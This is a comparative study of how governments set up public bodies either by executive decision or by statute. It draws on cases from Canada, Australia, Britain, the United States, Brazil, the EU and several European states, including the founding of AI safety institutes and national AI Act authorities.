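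### Starting administratively and legislating later: Canada and Australia

Canada created its Public Health Agency in response to the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease that killed 44 people in the country. Paul Martin's government promised the agency in early 2004 and set it up that September by order in council, a formal cabinet decision. Most of the agency's staff came from a branch of the federal health department.

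Martin's government opened the agency even though it had lost its majority in the June 2004 election. Passing legislation was harder, and a bill the Liberals introduced in November 2005 died when an election followed almost immediately. Stephen Harper's Conservatives, who also lacked a majority, introduced a similar bill in 2006, and it became law that December. The act established the agency in law and gave the Chief Public Health Officer a legal right to report to the public. By then, the agency had been operating for over two years under governments of both main parties.

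The Australian Centre for Disease Control followed a similar path, but the move to a statutory agency was planned from the start. Labor promised the centre before the 2022 election and opened an interim version inside the federal health department in January 2024. Parliament passed an act in 2025, and the permanent centre began work as a separate statutory agency in January 2026. Labor did not control the Senate, so it needed votes from outside the government to pass the act, but not to open the interim centre.

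Australian ministers have less room than British ones to rely on common-law powers. In *Williams v Commonwealth* (2012), a case about payments for school chaplains, the High Court rejected the idea that the federal government can spend money on anything a private person could. Ministers can still set up a small centre inside a department, because running a department is ordinary government business. But an Australian government would need statutory authority sooner than a British one to fund a large new programme through such a centre.

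| Body | Announced | Opened | Legal form when it opened | Act of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Centre | November 2015 | October 2016 | Part of GCHQ | None |
| UK Health Security Agency | August 2020 | April 2021, fully from October 2021 | Executive agency | None |
| UK AI Safety Institute | April 2023 as a taskforce, October 2023 as an institute | November 2023 | Part of DSIT | None |
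| Public Health Agency of Canada | Early 2004 | September 2004 | Agency under an order in council | December 2006 |
| Australian Centre for Disease Control | Before the 2022 election | January 2024 (interim) | Part of the health department | In effect from January 2026 |

Opening first let the Canadian and Australian agencies recruit, work and discover what powers they lacked while politicians negotiated. This fits the prediction that the constitution slows granting legal powers more than opening an office. The risk is that a body that seems to work well enough without an act will never get one. Calling the Australian centre "interim" made it more awkward for the government to leave it that way, whereas the British government described its AI institute as permanent on the day it launched.

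### Unclear remits, late scrutiny and dependence on a sponsor

An act has to list what a body is for, but ministers who create one by decision can leave that vague. For example, the original AI taskforce's mission combined checking AI for dangers with promoting its use, and ministers separated the two only after six months. They needed only a policy paper to do so, but they could widen or blur the remit again just as easily.

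Larger reorganisations can leave whole areas of work with no department responsible for them. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, moved its AI institute to the Cabinet Office and split its other responsibilities among departments. Seven weeks later, Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that ministers had admitted some parts of DSIT had still not been assigned to another department.

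Parliament tends to examine such decisions after the event. In *Machinery of Government Changes* (2007), the Commons Public Administration Select Committee complained that the prime minister "can effectively make almost any change at will" and called for a stronger parliamentary safeguard. The government replied, in the committee's *Third Special Report*, that prime ministers must be able to reorganise without undue delay and already answer to Parliament through written statements, the rules on public money and transfer of functions orders. The committee was not persuaded, and pointed out in its *First Report* of the following session that the Commons had passed the 1975 act without debate, as is usual for an act that only consolidates older laws.

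The government's three safeguards provide little check on a small AI unit. Such a unit has no statutory functions, so neither House has an order to annul. Ministers use written statements to inform Parliament of what has already happened, as Donelan did by letter in 2023. Financial scrutiny is more substantial, but auditors mostly look at money after a department has spent it.

Select committees can do more, because they can question ministers and outside experts in public. But most Commons committees are each assigned to a department, so a prime minister who abolishes a department also disrupts the committee that scrutinises it. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee held a hearing on the closure of DSIT, *Machinery of government changes* (2026), on 15 September, almost two months after the decision. Two days earlier, Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit*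 (2026) reported that the Commons was about to reduce the committee's official remit to the Government Office for Science. That remit would not cover the AI institute's new host.

The last weakness is that these bodies depend on a sponsor. The Institute for Government finds that prime ministers often create departments to signal their priorities or to please a colleague, and those reasons can disappear when the prime minister leaves office. The AI institute started quickly because of Sunak's personal interest. Even the companies' promises of access had been made to the taskforce, and in the founding paper the government could say only that it would seek the same for the institute.

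The NCSC depended less on its original sponsor. Osborne lost office in July 2016, but the centre still opened three months later. GCHQ had a legal duty to do much of the work, staff already doing it and its own reasons to want the centre. An AI institute has similar protection if its host department wants to keep it, but that protection is weak when a prime minister can break up the department at short notice.

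## Setting up a body by presidential order or by Congress

An American president can open a small AI testing unit about as easily as a British prime minister can. The president instructs a department, which places the unit inside an agency whose existing duties cover the work. The US AI Safety Institute began this way in November 2023. The two countries differ more when a government wants a separate agency, a leader who can make binding decisions, or new power over companies. For any of these, an American president has to persuade both chambers of Congress, which set their own timetables.

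### What presidents and secretaries can do alone

American officials have less freedom than British ministers, who can also rely on the Crown's common-law powers. A US department generally needs statutory authority for everything it does. *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (Cole, 2018), a legal briefing for Congress from the Congressional Research Service, concludes that Congress has the final say over how the executive branch organises itself. Officials who want to create or move a unit must find the authority in an existing law or ask Congress for a new one.

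Existing laws usually leave department heads plenty of room to decide who does the work. Many laws give a task to a department without specifying an office, and a general statute lets department heads distribute work among their staff. Since the 1950s, the legal functions of most departments have also belonged to the secretary, who can delegate them. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Reorganization* (2017) gives the Department of Commerce as an example. A 1950 reorganisation plan transferred almost all the functions of Commerce's bureaus to the secretary, who may assign them to any officer, agency or employee in the department.

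To set up a unit, a department secretary assigns one of the department's existing duties to a new team, appoints its leader, and pays for it from money that Congress has already granted for such work. A president can start the process with an executive order, which is a written instruction to the executive branch, but the order cannot grant powers that no law provides. If Congress has given a power to the president personally, the president can delegate it in writing to a department head and take it back at any time.

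A unit created this way can still be powerful. In 1982 the interior secretary set up the Minerals Management Service by directive to lease and regulate offshore oil and gas fields. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a later secretary split its work among three new units, again by directive. Congress had already given the department the power to regulate drilling, so the secretaries only had to decide which unit would use it. In 2023 the Commerce Department had no comparable power over AI developers to delegate.

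Secretaries cannot override a law that gives a task to a named office, and they cannot redirect money that Congress granted to a particular body for a particular task. Transfers between departments and mergers of agencies into a new department generally need legislation. Cole notes that courts have rarely tested these limits, perhaps because opponents struggle to show that a reorganisation has harmed them enough for them to sue. Congress and the executive have often settled their disputes by compromise instead.

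### What only Congress can do

The Appointments Clause of the Constitution separates creating an office from choosing who fills it. Congress creates the office by law. If the office is for a principal officer, meaning someone who exercises significant authority and reports directly to the president, the president nominates a person and the Senate votes on the nomination. Congress can let the president, a court or a department head appoint lower-ranking officers alone. According to Cole, the executive branch itself accepts that a president generally needs Congress to create an office headed by a principal officer.

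A commission that decided which AI models companies could release would therefore need an act of Congress, and its chair would need the Senate's approval. A testing unit inside NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce, needs neither. Its director makes no decisions that bind companies and works under the head of NIST, whom the Senate has already confirmed.

Congress also has to legislate if it wants the body to have some independence, because only a statute can set fixed terms or required qualifications that bind later presidents. But the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal.

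Only Congress can create new powers to compel companies. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) describes a committee that President Franklin Roosevelt set up by executive order in 1941 to combat racial discrimination in defence industries, at a time when Congress would not pass any civil rights law. Roosevelt paid for it from discretionary funds. The committee could receive and investigate complaints but had no formal power to prosecute. A bill introduced the next year would have established it in law and let it order employers to stop discriminating, but the bill never got out of a congressional committee. Roosevelt got an agency years before Congress would have created one, but it had to rely largely on persuasion and publicity, as AI safety institutes do now.

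### The reorganisation power that lapsed in 1984

Presidents once had a faster way to make large changes. Between 1932 and 1984, Congress periodically let them submit reorganisation plans (Congressional Research Service, *Presidential Reorganization Authority*, 2025). Under most versions of this power, a plan took effect unless one or both chambers voted it down. Presidents submitted more than 100 plans, and most took effect. Richard Nixon used one to create the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and Jimmy Carter used another to create the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

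From 1949 either chamber could reject a reorganisation plan by itself, so both were still veto players. But a plan took effect unless a chamber rejected it before the deadline, whereas an ordinary bill dies if a committee ignores it. Opponents therefore had to organise a majority in one chamber by then, and Congress could approve a new agency within months by taking no action.

The Supreme Court ended this arrangement in 1983. In *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, it ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. In 1984 Congress rewrote the procedure to require both chambers to approve a plan, and limited debate to speed up the process. No president used the new version before it expired at the end of that year.

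George W. Bush and Barack Obama both asked Congress to restore the power, without success. Members introduced new bills in February 2025, and a House committee approved one of them that March. But reviving the 1984 version alone would not let a president create a free-standing AI regulator. In testimony on the bill behind that version, kept by the Reagan Library, an administration witness said that presidents could no longer use a plan to create an agency outside the existing departments and agencies. Under those rules, creating the Environmental Protection Agency would have required a statute.

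The old plans still have legal force because Congress ratified them after the court's ruling. One of them lets the commerce secretary assign work freely within the department, which made it easy to set up an AI institute in 2023.

### Agencies that presidents created themselves

Howell and Lewis studied 425 agencies that appeared in the US government's official manual and began between 1946 and 1995. Of these, 245, or 58 percent, started without an ordinary act of Congress. Department secretaries or agency heads created most of the 245 by their own orders, and only 43 came from executive orders.

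| How the agency began | Number | Placed in the Executive Office of the President or a cabinet department | With fixed terms for leaders | Average years it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | 180 | 56% | 31% | 17.6 |
| Executive order | 43 | 67% | 0% | 8.8 |
| Department order | 172 | 84% | 0% | 12.1 |
| Reorganisation plan | 30 | 47% | 10% | 18.6 |

Presidents and their appointees kept close control of the agencies they created by executive or department order. None of these agencies gave its leaders fixed terms, and few limited whom the president could appoint. On average, they also lasted less time than agencies created by statute. The averages are rough because Howell and Lewis stopped counting in 1997, when many agencies were still operating. Agencies created by reorganisation plan lasted about as long as those created by statute, which fits the idea that a body survives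 longer when a new president cannot abolish it alone.

Howell and Lewis also tested whether presidents act alone more often when Congress is weak. They measured weakness by how far members' ideological positions differed within each chamber and between the two. A new agency was 10 or 18 percent more likely to come from executive action under a fairly divided Congress than under a fairly united one, depending on how they measured the gap between the chambers. The executive branch created about 1.5 to 2 more agencies a year under the most divided Congresses than under the most united ones. This second estimate rests on only 50 years of data, and Howell and Lewis warn that it is sensitive to the choice of measure.

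In one set of tests, presidents were less likely to act alone when the opposing party held Congress, even though that might seem to be when they had the strongest reason to. Howell and Lewis suggest that presidents expected such a Congress to refuse the money. In the other set, the party in control made no clear difference. Presidents seem to have more room to act alone when Congress is too divided to legislate than when it is united against them.

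An agency can also win support by starting work. John F. Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order in 1961, after Republicans had dismissed the idea of sending young volunteers abroad. By the time Congress took up a bill to establish it by statute, the Peace Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries, and closing it would have drawn opposition from its supporters.

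These findings apply only loosely to AI safety institutes. Howell and Lewis left out research institutions, and many small units never appear in the government manual. Their figures probably understate how often departments open new offices on their own.

### Founding the US AI Safety Institute

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It gave the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, 270 days to produce guidelines for safe AI development and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. It did not mention an AI safety institute. The order also required developers of the largest models to report to the government, using authority from a separate law, the Defense Production Act.

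Commerce announced the institute two days later, on 1 November, as the British AI Safety Summit opened. A copy of its press release, WKGC's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), states that the department "will establish" the institute through NIST to lead the government's work on AI safety, particularly evaluating the most advanced models. The next day, NIST (2023) described the institute as part of its response to the executive order and invited organisations to join a consortium to develop ways to test AI.

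NIST was a convenient host. Because it is a measurement and standards agency with no general power to regulate companies, developers had less reason to be wary of it than of a regulator. In a 2020 law, Congress had told NIST to develop AI standards and a framework for managing AI risks, which it published in January 2023. Existing law also allowed it to sign research agreements with companies. However, NIST had far less experience of secret intelligence than Britain's GCHQ.

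The institute's founding date is harder to determine. On 7 February 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as its first director. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on the risk framework, became chief technology officer. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership at U.S. AI*, uses both "will be established" and "was established" to describe the institute.

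Press accounts date the institute to either November 2023 or early 2024, and the department's own wording supports either date. The ambiguity had little legal effect because the institute had no powers beyond those NIST already had. For measuring speed, the relevant dates are 1 November 2023, when the institute was announced, and 7 February 2024, when it first clearly had a leader.

The day after Kelly's appointment, Raimondo announced the consortium's founding members. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the consortium's membership at more than 200 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon. Members agreed to help with nine areas of guidance, from testing methods to authenticating digital content, but joining did not oblige companies to hand over unreleased models.

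Access to models required separate agreements. On 29 August 2024 NIST announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. Kelly told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with the institute on testing. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of their first joint pre-deployment test, which covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released the model four weeks earlier.

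The American institute had a director three months after it was announced, and its first testing agreements after almost ten. Congress did not have to approve either step, although the institute still needed money. The British taskforce already had promises of priority access by June 2023. American developers had promised the White House in July 2023 to have outside experts test their models, but they had not promised NIST access. The American institute therefore spent much of its first year on the kind of negotiations that the British prime minister had started earlier.

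The agreements were voluntary and no statute required the institute to exist, so companies could legally have ignored it. Even so, leading AI companies wrote to Congress in July and October 2024 asking it to authorise the institute, arguing that this would make NIST's role more certain.

### CISA's three years in Congress

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect federal computer networks and essential services such as power and water. It began in 2007 as the National Protection and Programs Directorate, an office of a few hundred people inside the Department of Homeland Security. The secretary created the directorate under section 872 of the department's founding act, which lets the secretary reorganise the department after giving Congress 60 days' notice. Secretaries had used this power at least nine times by mid-2007. In May that year Congress barred the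 department from spending money on further reorganisations under section 872, and repeated the ban in later spending laws.

The directorate kept growing in the meantime. The Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber and Infrastructure Protection Transition Way Ahead* (2016) puts its size at more than 3,000 employees, plus over 13,000 contracted guards. The department wanted to turn it into an operational agency with a new name, combine its separate watch functions for cyber and physical threats, and move about 650 staff. Officials had rejected a purely cyber agency, partly because companies increasingly manage cyber and physical risks together. Under the spending ban, they could not reorganise the directorate the same way their predecessors had created it.

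The department sent Congress a plan in October 2015. Defense Daily (2015) reported that John Ratcliffe, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, was "disappointed" to have first learned of it from the press. He had also heard that the department meant to carry out parts of the plan without asking Congress. Suzanne Spaulding, who ran the directorate, acknowledged that Congress had to authorise any major reorganisation.

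A bill followed in June 2016, and the House Committee on Homeland Security approved it a day after its introduction. That November, Mitchell (2016) reported in *Push for DHS cyber reorganization to continue in lame-duck* that disputes over jurisdiction were still holding it up, even though the committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, had made it a top priority. The bill advanced no further and died when that Congress ended.

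McCaul introduced a new version on 24 July 2017 with sponsors from both parties, and the House leadership referred it to four committees. McCaul's committee approved it two days later by voice vote. The House passed it in December, but the Senate took almost ten months to pass an amended version. The House then had to vote again, on 13 November 2018, and President Donald Trump signed the act three days later. This was nearly 16 months after McCaul introduced the new version and more than three years after the department's plan.

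The delay seems to have arisen because several committees had a claim on the directorate's work and the Senate had many other bills to consider, not because of doubts about the agency's merits. Republicans held both chambers and the presidency throughout the second attempt, and Democrats had also sponsored the bill. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2017* (2017) includes an official estimate that the bill would impose no new operating requirements and cost almost nothing. Unified party control did not make Congress act quickly, because it gave nobody a reason to put a minor reorganisation ahead of more pressing business.

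The directorate was already doing the work, which limited the harm from the delay. Its head, Chris Krebs, stayed on as CISA's first director. The act gave the agency a clearer name and set out its structure in law, and the committee hoped this would help it recruit. If a country used the same route to create an AI body from nothing, it would have no testers during a similar three-year delay.

### The White House pandemic office

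Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by law, even though the office works for the president. Earlier arrangements had been vulnerable because presidents can reorganize their own advisers. Barack Obama had set up a global health security unit on the National Security Council staff, and the Trump White House broke it up in 2018, less than two years before COVID-19 appeared.

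Congress responded with part of the PREVENT Pandemics Act. A Senate committee approved the bill 20 to 2 in March 2022, and congressional leaders later added it to the government's annual spending package, which they introduced on 20 December. The Senate passed the package 68 to 29 on 22 December and the House passed it 225 to 201 the next day, according to the AAMC, which represents American medical schools. Biden signed it on 29 December.

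The nine-day figure is misleading because the law took years to prepare. Akin Gump's *Preparedness Policy Takes Shape* (2023), a law firm's briefing, calls the act the culmination of a multi-year, bipartisan process. Still, the package solved the problem that had held up CISA, because the office did not need its own place on the Senate's timetable and leaders had a deadline for keeping the government open. Members with doubts about the office would have had to vote against $1.7 trillion in spending to stop it. An AI oversight body could become law in the same way if its supporters had a bill ready and no party leader objected enough to take it out.

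The act created the office immediately, but the White House did not open it until 21 July 2023, almost seven months later. Its first director, the retired general Paul Friedrichs, started on 7 August. The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* lets the president appoint the director without Senate approval, so this part of the delay came from within the executive branch. The AI Safety Institute, which Congress had not established by law, got a director about three months after it was announced.

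The American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* (2023) reported that the office would take over the duties of the White House's COVID-19 and mpox response teams. Those teams had kept working while the new office was unstaffed, just as the old cyber directorate had kept working while Congress debated CISA.

### Brazil's provisional measures

Brazil also elects its president and Congress separately, but its president can make law first and ask Congress afterwards. Under Article 62 of the constitution, the president can issue a provisional measure in important and urgent cases, and it has the force of law at once. Congress then has 60 days, which it can extend once by another 60, to convert the measure into an ordinary law. Days when Congress is in recess don't count. If Congress rejects the measure or doesn't convert it in time, it lapses, and the president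 cannot issue it again in the same annual session.

The ban on repeating measures dates from 2001. Before then, presidents could renew a measure that Congress had not voted on, and some measures stayed in force for years. The present rules exclude certain subjects, including criminal law and most budget matters. They also put pressure on Congress to decide, because a measure that has waited 45 days blocks most other votes in the chamber considering it.

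In August 2018, Brazil's president, Michel Temer, signed a general data protection law but vetoed the articles that created an authority to enforce it. He said that the constitution lets only the president propose new executive bodies, and members of Congress had written these articles. On 27 December, five days before leaving office, Temer created the data protection authority by provisional measure and placed it inside the presidency.

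The next president, Jair Bolsonaro, inherited the measure and its deadline. Congress approved an amended version at the end of May 2019, days before the measure would have lapsed, and Bolsonaro signed it into law on 8 July. By then the authority had existed in law for more than six months but had no staff. The government issued the decree setting out its structure in August 2020, and the Senate approved its five directors that October. They took office in November, almost two years after Temer's measure.

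Unlike a US president, a Brazilian president can create a regulator and write its powers into law on the same day, but the measure lapses if Congress does not act within months. An American institute that relies on a department's existing powers has no such deadline and can continue for years without a vote.

Altintas and Marin expected presidents to give up control of a policy late in their terms, and Temer's timing fits that prediction. The authority's form fits less well, since Temer kept it inside the presidency instead of making it independent. In June 2022 Bolsonaro used another provisional measure to give the authority a separate legal identity, and Congress converted the measure into law in October. This second change was much quicker in practice because the authority already had directors and staff who could use the new status immediately.

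## Setting up a body by negotiated law in consensus systems

In consensus systems, most of the bargaining over what a body will do and who will run it happens before the final vote on the law. It involves coalition parties, states or cantons, and in the EU the member states. A Brazilian president, by contrast, can write a regulator's powers into law and bargain with Congress afterwards. Bargaining first makes the law slow, but consensus systems also have quicker routes. The European Commission created its AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act, by its own decision in early 2024. Germany needed until July 2026 to pass a law naming the national authorities that would enforce the act.

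### Where the bargaining takes place

Coalition parties usually make their first bargain before taking office, in a written coalition agreement. The agreement can settle which body should get a task, but the body still needs a law or order before it can start. Belgium's agreement for 2025 to 2029 points to the postal and telecoms regulator as the main AI supervisor. By June 2026, Belgium had not appointed that regulator or any other, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how countries apply the AI Act. Coalition agreements take effect much faster when they concern only the government's own departments. Germany's Christian Democrats and Social Democrats agreed in spring 2025 to create a digital ministry, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz set it up by decree on 6 May, the day he took office.

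A proposed law next goes out for consultation. The Swiss constitution gives cantons, parties and interested groups the right to comment on important bills, and they normally have at least three months to do so. Opponents of a Swiss law can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, so the government has good reason to find serious objections early. German ministries also send their drafts to state governments and associations, partly because the states will consider the bill again in the Bundesrat.

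A German government bill normally goes to the Bundesrat, which has six weeks to comment, before it goes to the Bundestag. The bill returns to the Bundesrat after the Bundestag passes it. The states also care who carries out the law, because under the German constitution they carry out federal laws unless it provides otherwise. If the federal government wants to give a task to its own agency, it may have to show that it has the power to take that task away from the states.

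Governments can give the job to an existing regulator instead of founding a new body, as most EU countries have done or plan to do under the AI Act. This saves time on offices and hiring, but regulators may compete for the job, and sometimes none of them is willing to pay for it.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, after a white paper and a public consultation the year before. The European Parliament wanted the act to create an independent AI Office with its own legal personality. The negotiators instead put the office inside the Commission in the political agreement of 8 December 2023, so the Commission could set it up without waiting for the act.

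The European Commission set up the office 47 days later. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) made it part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, and the office drew on staff and money the department already had. The decision took effect on 21 February. Member states unanimously approved the text of the AI Act on 2 February, after months of fierce negotiations, according to *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (Munch, 2024). The act entered into force only in August.

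The Commission said it wanted preparations to start as soon as possible. It did not need member states' consent, because it organises its own departments, but it could not give the office powers that EU law did not yet provide. One of the office's listed tasks was to investigate breaches of the "forthcoming Regulation", which was not yet law. In the meantime, the office could develop tests for AI models, prepare guidance and organise work on codes of practice. The final AI Act refers to the decision when it defines the AI Office, but it gives the legal powers to the Commission as a whole, so the Commission can reorganise the office by itself.

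The Commission could also easily add to the office's work. CFG reports that it gave the office the duties of an AI safety institute only when governments announced their international network of institutes. Singapore's institute also grew out of an older organisation, CFG notes, yet it had already tested a frontier model for harmful behaviour by autumn 2024. Building on an existing organisation therefore cannot by itself explain the AI Office's slow start on technical work.

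The AI Office only partly shows that the Commission can avoid negotiation, because by January 2024 the Parliament and the member states had already settled the hardest questions. The Commission knew roughly what the law would require, and it gained a head start of about five months on an act that took more than three years.

### HERA and the agencies that need a regulation

The Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) is a better test, because the European Commission created it when no major law was pending to define its job. HERA helps develop, buy and stockpile vaccines, medicines and equipment for health crises. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for such a body in September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. A year later, the Commission founded it through the *Commission Decision of 16.9.2021 establishing the Health Emergency Preparedness and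 Response Authority* (2021), which took effect the same day. Agence Europe's *Commission unveils its new European Health emergency preparedness and Response Authority* reported that HERA should be fully operational by early 2022.

HERA is a "Commission service", in effect another department, rather than the independent authority its name suggests. The Commission appoints its head. It gave each member state a representative on a board that offers opinions on HERA's plans and budget but cannot veto them, and the Parliament may send an observer. The Commission also promised to review HERA's structure and mandate by 2025.

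Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission Launches European Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority*, a law firm's note, contrasts HERA with two autonomous agencies, the European Medicines Agency and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. The EU creates such agencies by regulation, so the Commission has to propose a law, and both the Parliament and the Council usually have to pass it. The Commission proposed the disease centre in July 2003, after that year's SARS outbreak. The regulation passed in April 2004 and the centre opened in May 2005, which was quick by EU standards. The Commission proposed the EU's anti-money-laundering authority in July 2021, two months before it founded HERA, but that authority did not begin work until July 2025. Agencies created by regulation take longer to set up, but they have their own legal identity and management boards with members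 from every national government, and the Commission cannot close them alone.

HERA also shows how the two routes differ in speed. The Commission created HERA by a single decision. On the same day, in response to the same crisis, it proposed a separate regulation for use in health emergencies, with measures to monitor supplies and gather information from manufacturers. The Council adopted the regulation 13 months later, in October 2022, even though the procedure was shortened because it did not require a vote in the Parliament.

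### Naming national authorities under the AI Act

The Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, but the AI Act leaves most supervision of AI systems to the member states. Each state had to name at least two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. Market surveillance authorities check whether AI systems comply and can impose penalties. Notifying authorities approve the organisations that certify some of those systems. One market surveillance authority must also serve as the country's single point of contact. Governments must give these bodies adequate money, staff and technical resources (*Art. 70 AI Act*, an unofficial copy on ai-act-law.eu).

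Most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of their plans. In the latest official count, from March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that the Commission's list contained contact points for eight of the 27 countries. That count overstates progress, because the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of its eight entries, for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision. But the list also omits Denmark, whose law took effect on the day of the deadline.

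According to the Future of Life Institute, nine countries had named both kinds of authority by 17 June 2026, another 12 had named one kind or announced a plan, and six had named neither. Germany joined the first group at the end of July.

The EU kept the 2025 deadline, but later that year the Commission proposed delaying some of the rules these authorities would enforce. The proposal, known as the AI Omnibus, would have the requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment start by December 2027 instead of in August 2026. Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) described the proposal as still awaiting adoption in April. The possible delay may have made governments that had missed the deadline less anxious to catch up.

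The type of political system does not predict which countries were on time. The nine countries that had finished by June include consensus systems such as Denmark and Finland, as well as Malta, where one party normally governs alone. Ireland and Hungary used government orders instead of acts of parliament. Greece, which Tsebelis classed with Britain as having a single veto player, had not named any authorities, and neither had Estonia, a small unitary country with one chamber. Both governments apparently faced few obstacles other than competing priorities.

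An early start did not guarantee quick completion. Spain founded a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the AI Act became law, but in June 2026 it still needed a law to name its notifying authority. Poland chose to create a new commission, and its lower house did not pass the bill until that month.

### Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands

| | Draft or bill | Law in force | Who supervises | What may explain the timing |
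|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Passed in May 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Three existing bodies, led by the digital government agency | One chamber, no states, no new body |
| Germany | Ministry draft in September 2025, bill in February 2026 | 29 July 2026 | Federal Network Agency, sector regulators and state authorities | Coalition collapse, then disputes over the division of work |
| Netherlands | Draft in April 2026 | Not yet in June 2026 | Ten sector regulators, two of them coordinating | Cabinet collapse, then a complex division of work |

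Denmark divided the work among its Agency for Digital Government, its data protection authority and the administration of its courts. Its three-party government had to get the act through only one chamber and had no states to consult. Denmark was also due to chair meetings of EU ministers from July 2025, so missing an EU deadline would have been more embarrassing. These are plausible reasons for its speed, although Estonia had similar constitutional advantages and moved more slowly.

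In Germany, the first obstacle was the collapse of Olaf Scholz's three-party coalition in November 2024, three months after the AI Act entered into force. The next day the KI Bundesverband (2024), an industry association, warned that urgent legislation must not stall indefinitely. An early draft of the German law, from before the change of government, left open how the economics and justice ministries would share some of the costs. Friedrich Merz's coalition took office in May 2025 and moved work on the law to the new digital ministry. On 31 July, Datenschutz Hamburg complained in *Frist zur Benennung von KI Aufsicht abgelaufen* (2025) that companies and public bodies still had no official contact for questions about the act. The ministry, BMDS (2025), published its draft that September, after the deadline for naming oversight authorities.

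The coalition's collapse explains roughly six months of delay. The new government then took nine more months to produce a bill. One difficulty was that the states did not want much of the work. In a 2025 resolution, the Bundesrat argued that federal or EU authorities should supervise AI in products, since otherwise every state would have to build up the same expertise. In the eventual bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the federal government estimated that supervision would cost €49 million a year, of which states and municipalities would pay about €33 million.

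The constitution limited how far Germany's federal government could help. In its reply to the Bundesrat, the government maintained that only state authorities could supervise the states' own use of AI, because the states are not mere branches of the federation. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a research centre, reports that some legal scholars doubt the constitution allows even the role planned for the Federal Network Agency. A treaty between the states and the federation could have set up a single authority. According to comments from the city-state of Hamburg, the federal government considered and rejected this for lack of time. It had already missed the deadline, and chose a more fragmented system that it could legislate for sooner.

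Regulators also competed for the work. Data protection authorities wanted part of it, and the head of Hamburg's authority said so publicly. According to the Weizenbaum-Institut, the arguments against them were that the task should not be split among many bodies and that they had no experience of regulating products. The bill gave most of the work to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy. An independent chamber inside it would supervise AI that police, border guards and courts use. The finance ministry has no constitutional veto, but it evidently had enough influence to get one written into the bill. The agency may act against federal tax authorities only with the ministry's agreement, and if the two cannot agree in time, the ministry takes over the case.

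The legal scholar Philipp Hacker suggested another cause in the Science Media Center press briefing *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. He said that the draft might breach EU law and that ministers might have delayed it to reconsider, but called this pure speculation.

Parliament moved faster than the ministries. Merz sent the bill to the Bundesrat on 13 February 2026 and declared it especially urgent, citing the missed deadline and the threat of EU legal action. The government could then send it to the Bundestag without waiting the full six weeks. The Bundestag first debated the bill on 20 March, a week before the Bundesrat's time for comment ran out, so the two chambers' work overlapped. The Bundestag passed it in June. According to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, a statement from an association of testing companies, the Bundesrat then let the bill proceed. The Bundesgesetzblatt's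 *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) does not mention the Bundesrat's consent, which suggests that the states could have delayed the law but not blocked it.

The formal procedure, from Merz's letter to the law taking effect, lasted five and a half months. An election, a change of ministry and negotiations inside the executive took up the preceding 18 months. The number of chambers that had to vote therefore does not explain most of the delay. Companies could get advice before the law took effect, because the Federal Network Agency opened an AI Act advice desk in July 2025, a year before it had legal authority to enforce the Act. Austria opened a similar desk and still had no market surveillance authority in June 2026.

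The Netherlands also lost its government, a four-party cabinet, in June 2025, two months before the deadline, and a new one took office only in early 2026. The draft law followed in April. It would divide the work among ten sector regulators, including the central bank and the financial markets authority, with the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate as coordinators. These two had published their recommendations in November 2024, so the government already had a plan. The timing suggests that the political gap was the main cause of the delay, but dividing the work among ten regulators would probably have been slow under any cabinet. After consultation, a Dutch bill still needs advice from the Council of State and votes in both chambers.

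### Two cyber agencies: Germany's BSI and the Swiss federal office

Germany, a consensus system, created its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) by statute. The Bundestag passed the founding act in December 1990, and the office opened on 1 January 1991 with staff from a government cipher office. Unlike Britain's NCSC, the BSI needed its own act, because the German constitution requires a federal law to create an independent federal authority of this kind. Such a law does not need the Bundesrat's consent.

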